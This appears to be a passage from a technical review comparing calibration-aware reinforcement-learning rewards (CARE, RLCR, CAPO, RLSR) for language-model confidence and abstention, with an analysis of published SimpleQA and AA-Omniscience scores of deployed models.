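4. Two diversity rewards favor confidences that few other answers share. The entropy reward counts the answers in each of 100 equal bins, and the uniqueness reward counts the answers within one percentage point of the stated confidence.
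5. The total reward adds these terms to rewards for correctness, correct formatting and a low Brier score. Correctness and formatting each have a weight of 0.5. The Brier term, the two diversity rewards and the seven coverage rewards taken together have 0.1 each.

Suppose the pool consists of Model 1's ten answers from the earlier example, with confidences running from 95% down to 5% in steps of ten points. At a limit of 0%, the first three answers qualify, so the threshold is 75%. At a limit of 20%, the first six qualify, so the threshold is 45%. The wrong answer at 65% earns +0.01 at the 0% limit, because it is just below the threshold, and −0.04 at the 20% limit. The right answer at 55% earns −0.04 at the 0% limit and +0.01 at the 20% limit.

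Taken alone, the coverage reward favours extreme confidence. One answer in 384 hardly moves the thresholds, so for an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is (2*p* − 1) times the signed squared distance. This is highest at 100% confidence when *p* is above 0.5, and at 0% when *p* is below 0.5. Even an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which a cautious user should decline, gets the highest expected reward at 100% confidence. The diversity rewards probably prevent this by lowering the reward for crowded confidence values. The incentive towards extreme confidence is strongest for the surest and least sure answers, so those would tend to end up at the outermost values, with the doubtful answers in between.

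The weights also affect accuracy. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.81 from the coverage reward, while a right answer with 100% confidence earns 0.01. A coverage weight of 0.1 reduces this 0.80 advantage to 0.08, far less than the 0.5 reward for being right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that raising the coverage weight carelessly can produce a model that gives terrible answers with 0% confidence.

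### Equal accuracy and unequal coverage

The table gives averages over three math benchmarks: Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K. In the last row, a separate classifier judges the answers of an RLVR model.

| Method | Accuracy | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% | C@30% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 70.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.310 |
| RLCR | 73.1% | 0.8% | 32.9% | 57.0% | 91.2% | 0.193 |
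| CARE | 73.1% | 42.4% | 52.9% | 76.4% | 91.4% | 0.125 |
| RLVR with classifier | 73.7% | 33.6% | 52.7% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 0.128 |

CARE's advantage over RLCR is largest at strict limits and disappears at 30%. The repeated 33.3% for RLVR probably means that a user could accept every answer on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and none on the other two.

RLCR does badly at strict risk limits because its confidence scores take only a few round values, such as 80% and 90%, which leaves many answers tied. On Big-Math alone, its coverage is 0.1% at a 15% risk limit and 68.3% at a 20% limit. Hundreds of answers must therefore become available almost together as the limit is relaxed, and the user can't pick out the safer ones. CARE's scores are also often round but include many other values, and its coverage on Big-Math rises steadily, from 34.5% at a 5% limit to 74.2% at 15% and 85.0% at 20%.

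ECE would not have revealed this difference. After Rodriguez and Rohrbach rescaled both models' confidences, RLCR had the lower ECE on math, at 0.087 against 0.125 for CARE. Someone comparing only accuracy and ECE would choose RLCR, although CARE could answer far more of the questions at a 5% error limit. AUROC favors CARE on math, at 0.84 against 0.68, but it can also miss a large difference. When the HotpotQA-trained models are tested on HotpotQA, CARE and RLCR have similar AUROC (0.81 and 0.79) and accuracy (87.6% and 86.1%), but C@5% is 74.7% for CARE and 34.7% for RLCR.

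The classifier comes close to CARE on math, which weakens the case for training confidence into the answering model, at least on familiar tasks. On other subjects, the classifier's C@5% drops to 1.5%, compared with 15.9% for CARE.

Coverage at very strict limits is less reliable. CARE's average C@1% on math is 18.2%, but on Big-Math it is 0.1%, or one question in 1,000. The results also vary between models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, and averaged two runs. On math, CARE raised C@10% from 0% to 37.7% but C@5% only from 0% to 0.7%. CARE's accuracy was slightly higher than RLCR's in all four comparisons.

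### Why training does not spread the confidences

Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame rewards that are computed separately for each answer, which they think push confidences towards 0 and 1. But the expected Brier score is best when the stated confidence matches the chance that the answer is right, so it pushes confidences to those extremes only when the model can tell which answers are right. RLCR's confidences also cluster at several round numbers, not just at 0 and 1.

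A better explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model already states, as Wang and colleagues point out. They found that the distribution of these values before training, which they call the confidence prior, was concentrated on a few high values for right and wrong answers alike in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo3-7B. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it stated few different confidence values per question throughout training. They saw the same pattern with other confidence rewards.

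A confidence value that a model rarely states would spread slowly during training. If a model states 30% confidence in one response out of 100, that value will appear in about 8% of GRPO groups of eight responses and about 28% of groups of 32. The other groups give no evidence that 30% would have earned a higher reward than the usual 90%. A value such as 93%, which a model may state once in 10,000 responses, would almost never appear.

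CARE's diversity rewards increase the reward for rare confidence values that appear in the model's responses, but they don't add new ones. In a pool of 384 answers, an answer with a unique confidence gets about 0.27 more reward, after weighting, than one with the same confidence as 60% of the pool. This difference is more than half the reward for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT adds new values before reinforcement learning starts, and they report that it improves both selective prediction and calibration.

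### Removing parts of the CARE reward

Rodriguez and Rohrbach retrained the math model with different parts of the reward removed. In the last column of the table, accuracy is averaged over five benchmarks outside math.

| Reward | Math C@5% | Math AURC | Math accuracy | Accuracy outside math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 | 73.1% | 53.6% |
| No Brier term | 40.3% | 0.121 | 73.9% | 56.5% |
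| Only the 0% risk limit | 33.1% | 0.127 | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| No coverage rewards | 16.3% | 0.193 | 72.4% | 55.7% |
| No uniqueness reward | 30.2% | 0.132 | 72.3% | 59.7% |
| No entropy reward | 20.1% | 0.147 | 73.2% | 60.2% |

Without the coverage rewards, the model has the same AURC as RLCR, but its C@5% is 16.3%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. Spreading out the confidences seems to help at strict risk limits even when the overall ranking is no better. Adding the coverage rewards improves the ranking. Every version includes at least one diversity reward, so it is unclear whether the coverage rewards would work without one.

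The diversity rewards may lower accuracy outside math, which the main comparison on math does not show. Removing either reward raised accuracy outside math by more than six points, while math accuracy changed by less than one point. The rewards may take some of the training signal away from answering well, perhaps with the largest effect on unfamiliar subjects. The difference could also be due to variation between training runs, since Rodriguez and Rohrbach give no error bars for these results.

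C@5% also depended on how many answers CARE pooled to compute its thresholds. It was zero with only the 32 answers to a single question, 42.4% with 384 answers, and 28.7% with 2,304. It was zero again with 5,000 or 10,000 answers saved from earlier training steps, probably because the model's knowledge or its way of stating confidence had changed since then.

### Outside the training domain

A comparison is harder to interpret when accuracy and ranking both change. BC-Beta, a variant of Wu and colleagues' reward, gives extra weight to very strict and very loose risk limits, which makes it similar to a logarithmic score. The table compares it with the other methods outside their training domains.

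The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how far AURC is below the error rate, which is the AURC expected from random confidences.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | C@5% | AURC | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | RLVR | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.501 | 0.004 |
| Math | RLCR | 56.6% | 4.9% | 0.387 | 0.047 |
| Math | BC-Beta | 55.7% | 11.6% | 0.376 | 0.067 |
| Math | CARE | 53.6% | 15.9% | 0.377 | 0.087 |
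| HotpotQA | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.460 | 0.001 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2% | 12.3% | 0.366 | 0.072 |
| HotpotQA | BC-Beta | 63.4% | 14.8% | 0.305 | 0.061 |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 58.0% | 23.6% | 0.332 | 0.088 |

After math training, CARE is three points less accurate than RLCR but has a slightly better AURC, because its better ranking outweighs the lost accuracy. It also has higher coverage at every risk limit that Rodriguez and Rohrbach report, up to 30%. RLCR is the better choice for a user who needs every question answered. The accuracy gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it, though another pair of training runs might give a different gap.

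After HotpotQA training, BC-Beta has the best AURC, mainly because it is the most accurate. Its 5.4-point accuracy lead over CARE would lower AURC by 0.054 if the two models' rankings contributed equally, but CARE's better ranking offsets half of that. CARE has higher coverage at a 5% risk limit, and the two models' coverage differs by less than a point at limits from 10% to 20%.

BC-Beta scored 9.5 points higher than RLVR on tasks outside the training domain, but it did worse on HotpotQA itself, getting 81.9% right compared with 87.7% for RLVR. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so this gap is also about 3.5 standard errors. Whether BC-Beta appears to raise or lower accuracy therefore depends on which tasks a developer tests.

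### Why the same models have different accuracy figures

Rodriguez and Rohrbach found RLCR 2.8 points more accurate than RLVR on math. This is weak evidence that RLCR's reward improves accuracy, because they tested the models Damani and colleagues had released and did not retrain either method. Damani and colleagues had reported nearly equal accuracy for these models, 72.9% for RLVR and 72.7% for RLCR. In the new test, RLCR's accuracy barely changed, while RLVR's fell to 70.3%.

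RLVR's lower score may be due to the prompt, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach asked the RLVR model to state a confidence, which it had not been trained to do. In the row with the classifier, where the model does not have to state a confidence, its accuracy is 73.7%. RLCR is 0.6 points below that figure, but 2.8 points above RLVR's score with the confidence prompt.

They also tried RLCR with a third of the usual weight on the Brier term, a change that restored the accuracy Xuan and colleagues' search agents had lost. On these math problems, accuracy was 71.8%, slightly below that of ordinary RLCR, so the full Brier term does not seem to have caused a similar loss here.

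The HotpotQA scores differ much more. Damani and colleagues reported 62.1% for RLCR, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach reported 86.1%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the original "distractor" version, which mixes the supporting paragraphs with irrelevant ones, instead of HotpotQA-Modified, and they had a Llama model judge the answers.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the RLCR test protocol in a way that suggests grading is the main difference. It describes a test of 1,000 questions from the same original version, but with exact-match grading, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference. A judge can also accept "the USA" for "United States". If Damani and colleagues used that test, the two scores come from similar questions graded under different rules. Either way, absolute scores from the two papers are not comparable.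 High accuracy also makes loose risk limits uninformative. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's HotpotQA test, nearly every method can answer all the questions without exceeding a 15% limit.

### CAPO and ranking by token probabilities

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (CAPO), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use perplexity to measure a model's confidence in its response, instead of asking the model to state a confidence. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens in its response, so lower perplexity means higher confidence.

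CAPO compares every pair of right and wrong responses to the same question. Let *d* be the model's confidence in the right response minus its confidence in the wrong one, where confidence is the average log-probability per token. GRPO without division by the standard deviation pushes every pair apart with the same strength. CAPO instead minimizes log(1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*)), where *τ* is a constant (0.5 for the 7B model), so the push is strongest when the model is more confident in the wrong response. At *τ* = 0.5, it is 2.7 times as strong for a pair with *d* = −0.5 as for one with *d* = +0.5.

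CAPO still always gives right responses a positive score and wrong ones a negative score, so it creates no incentive to answer badly. It also ignores right responses that had very low probability under the original model, on the theory that they were lucky guesses, and wrong responses that had very high probability, since their reasoning may have been nearly correct. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early in training.

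Wang, Lou and colleagues prove that GRPO's objective does not guarantee a better ranking. This is weaker than their claim that the equal push in GRPO inevitably damages the ranking, but in their experiments the ranking did get worse as accuracy rose during GRPO training.

Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were trained on 20,000 problems and tested on six math benchmarks. CAPO's accuracy was comparable to GRPO's or better, and it was the highest among the six methods on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva. On AIME 2025, the AUROC within questions rose from 0.54 with GRPO to 0.79 with CAPO for the 7B model, and from 0.63 to 0.78 for the 1.5B model.

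AUROC computed within questions does not measure whether a user can decide which questions to accept. Suppose a model's right and wrong responses have perplexities of 1.3 and 1.4 on one question, and 1.1 and 1.2 on another. The right response has the lower perplexity on both questions, so the average within-question AUROC is 1. But any threshold that accepts the right response at 1.3 also accepts the wrong one at 1.2, so the AUROC over all four responses is 0.75.

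The precision-coverage test, where precision means selective accuracy, is therefore more relevant to abstention. CAPO had the best overall curves for both model sizes. GRPO had about the same accuracy as CAPO at full coverage but lower precision when it could decline questions, so CAPO's advantage comes from ranking. SimKO had high precision at low coverage but fell behind as coverage increased because it was less accurate overall. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was 7.7 points below GRPO's.

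Better ranking also helped when a system chose among several answers to the same problem. For the 7B model, accuracy on the two AIME sets was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60.

### RLSR and a threshold chosen in advance

Luo and colleagues' method, RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward), uses a reward based on AURC. It pools 1,536 answers from 48 questions and ranks them by stated confidence. The reward for each answer is its AURC weight, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With ten answers, the weight would be 2.93 for the most confident and 0.1 for the least confident, the same 29-to-1 ratio as in AURC.

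RLSR has no separate reward for correctness. Every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, but the difference is tiny for answers at the bottom of the ranking. The method may therefore do little to improve a model's answers to questions where it has learned to state low confidence.

Luo and colleagues trained their RLVR baseline with the same prompt as RLCR and RLSR, including the request for a confidence. Ma and colleagues' comparison lacked such a baseline. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on tasks like those in training. The HotpotQA results average the modified and original versions.

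| Trained on | Method | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 |
| Math | RLVR | 0.28 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 0.25 |
| Math | RLCR | 0.26 | 76.7% | 73.6% | 0.12 |
| Math | RLSR | 0.24 | 78.8% | 76.4% | 0.18 |

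RLSR has the best selective accuracy, and RLCR has the best ECE. The table of main results omits raw accuracy, but Luo and colleagues say that RLSR's error rate at full coverage is typically similar to or slightly higher than that of the other methods. Any loss of raw accuracy therefore appears small.

They also compared the models' confidence on HotpotQA questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, which removes the effect of differences in accuracy. RLSR's average confidence was 89% on the right answers and 52% on the wrong ones. RLCR's averages were 45% and 39%.

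Rodriguez and Rohrbach got the opposite result when they added RLSR's reward to their own training setup. RLSR had a worse AURC than RLCR in all four of their comparisons, and its C@5% on math was zero. One possible reason is that they trained all of the model's parameters, whereas Luo and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones. Pool size may also matter, since Luo and colleagues found that smaller pools made RLSR worse outside the training domain. Each group's method did better in its own tests, so neither result settles which reward is better.

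Luo and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, choosing the threshold before seeing the test answers. They set a target of 75% accuracy for the HotpotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy at full coverage was between 57% and 59% for all three methods. For each model, the researchers looked for a threshold that met the target on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 new ones.

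No threshold worked for RLVR, whose most confident answers were only 66.6% accurate. On the new questions, RLCR's threshold gave 72.2% accuracy (13 of 18) at 1.4% coverage, and RLSR's gave 78.9% (30 of 38) at 3.0%. One more right answer among the 18 would have put RLCR above the target too. The 95% confidence interval for RLSR's accuracy is about 64% to 89%, so RLSR may not reliably meet the target either. Even if it does, a clinic using it would have to send 97% of the questions to a human.

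## What published scores of deployed models can show

Commercial developers rarely publish experiments like those on small open models, so outsiders have to rely on benchmark scores. A few benchmarks count right, wrong and declined answers separately. These counts show how many correct answers a cautious model loses by declining to answer and how many errors it avoids, but not whether calibration-aware training made it cautious.

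### OpenAI's models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues published their SimpleQA comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini in September 2025. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives the same figures for those two models and adds figures for five other OpenAI models. None of the models could browse the web. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

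| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered only 48% of them, its selective accuracy would still have been 24%, so it would have got about 12% of all the questions right and 36% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini, which also answered 48%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Compared with o4-mini's actual results, gpt-5-thinking-mini had 0.04 fewer correct answers for each error avoided, whereas random declining would have had 0.32 fewer.

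More than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were still wrong. If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a right answer helps, that user would have been better off ignoring both models.

The larger models declined to answer slightly more often than their predecessors but still got slightly more questions right. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of correct answers rose by one percentage point and the share of wrong answers fell by six. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the correct share rose by two points and the wrong share fell by five.

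The result for gpt-5-thinking-nano is harder to interpret. The model declined 58% of the questions, yet its selective accuracy was 26%, barely above o4-mini's. If it would have got all the declined questions wrong, declining raised its accuracy from 11% to 26%. If it would have got 26% of them right, it did no better than declining at random. Only a test that forced it to answer every question could show how many it would have got right.

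### How the Omniscience benchmark scores answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a larger benchmark of this kind in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, then added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

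Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the correct-answer rate.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declined questions count as zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which the leaderboard's summary does not state.

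The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. It is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, about 24% of its answers are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although it has made no new errors.

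This also affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example, the extra correct answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy but subtracts 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the overall score falls slightly. Both measures had a weight of 6.25% in January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% and 4% in June.

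A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly. On one 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model that cannot read Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that can read some has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

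### How the penalty for an error changes the ranking

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on version 1.1, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that these figures imply, and each model's score at several values of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. The selective accuracies leave out partial answers.

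| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partial | 10% | 37% |
| Selective accuracy | 76% | 93% |
| Score at λ = 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 2 | 45 |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 ranks first when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon overtakes it when the penalty, λ, reaches about 0.54. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can check an answer in seconds, and Carbon is better for someone who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong.

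Carbon's higher selective accuracy doesn't prove that it is better at detecting its own errors. Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions, so it would have to drop 27 answers per 100 questions to match Carbon's coverage. If about 17 of those were wrong, it would also match Carbon's selective accuracy. If confidence separated its right and wrong answers well enough, dropping the least confident ones could raise its selective accuracy above Carbon's, but this can't be tested because the published scores don't include confidences.

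Declining even more questions seems to bring little benefit. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. Its net score must be below Fable 5.1's 46, so it can have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. Choosing Argon over Carbon therefore means losing at least three correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only when errors are very harmful.

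### Newer models against their predecessors

Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. The pairs below use scores from the original version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis published the Gemini scores by March 2026, and the Claude scores come from August and September editions of its *AA-Omniscience* page. The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and net score.

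| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The Gemini pair is the clearest example of a model becoming more cautious with almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of correct answers was one percentage point lower and its share of errors was 18 points lower, so it lost about 0.06 correct answers per error avoided. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined questions at random, it would have lost 1.4 correct answers per error avoided. With 6,000 questions, a one-point fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

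Anthropic's models moved slightly the other way. Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, and its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about two points, so its net score stayed at 43. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, 14 points higher than for an earlier Opus model. This does not necessarily mean that Claude Opus 5 made more errors. If accuracy had also risen from 45% to 60%, each model would have answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly.

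Net scores can also rise because models know more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Fable 5.1 was one point behind. In the table, Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers was 16 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while its share of right answers was 11 points higher and its share of declined or partial answers was only 5 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore corresponds to more correct answers, with little increase in caution.

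### Why training cannot take the credit

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a training method. The developers do not publish full training recipes, and a new version may differ in its pre-training data, size, post-training and how long it reasons before answering. Google could have reduced Gemini's errors with an abstention reward, but the scores would look the same if it had used supervised examples of declining to answer or changed the model in some other way.

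Longer reasoning alone might make a model decline more questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time reasoning, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might use the extra reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer. But the o1 models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not establish that longer reasoning caused the difference.

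Size affects how many facts a model knows. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy at the benchmark's launch partly because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore got about 39% of all questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 49%. Because their accuracy is equal, Grok 4 is better for a user at any positive λ, but the two models may still differ in size and data.

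The prompt can affect a model's score as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points on SimpleQA when told to guess, which is as large as the gap in accuracy between Fable 5.1 and Carbon. A model that declines more questions under a benchmark's standard prompt may only have a different default policy, which a user could change.

Small differences between scores may also be noise. Artificial Analysis asks each of its 3,000 questions once, so an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The top three accuracy scores on version 1.1 are 68%, 67% and 66%, so their order is uncertain. Memorized questions appear to be a smaller problem, because Artificial Analysis found that across 86 models, net scores on published questions averaged 0.2 points below those on private ones.

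Finally, a risk-coverage curve is needed for each model, but most models have only one point. Some of the data for these curves may already exist. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis uses a prompt that asks for a confidence score with each answer, but reports only accuracy. Publishing the confidence scores alongside the grades would let others calculate AUROC and compare models at equal coverage. To measure the effect of calibration-aware training, a developer would also have to release results for two versions of the same model that differ only in the training reward.
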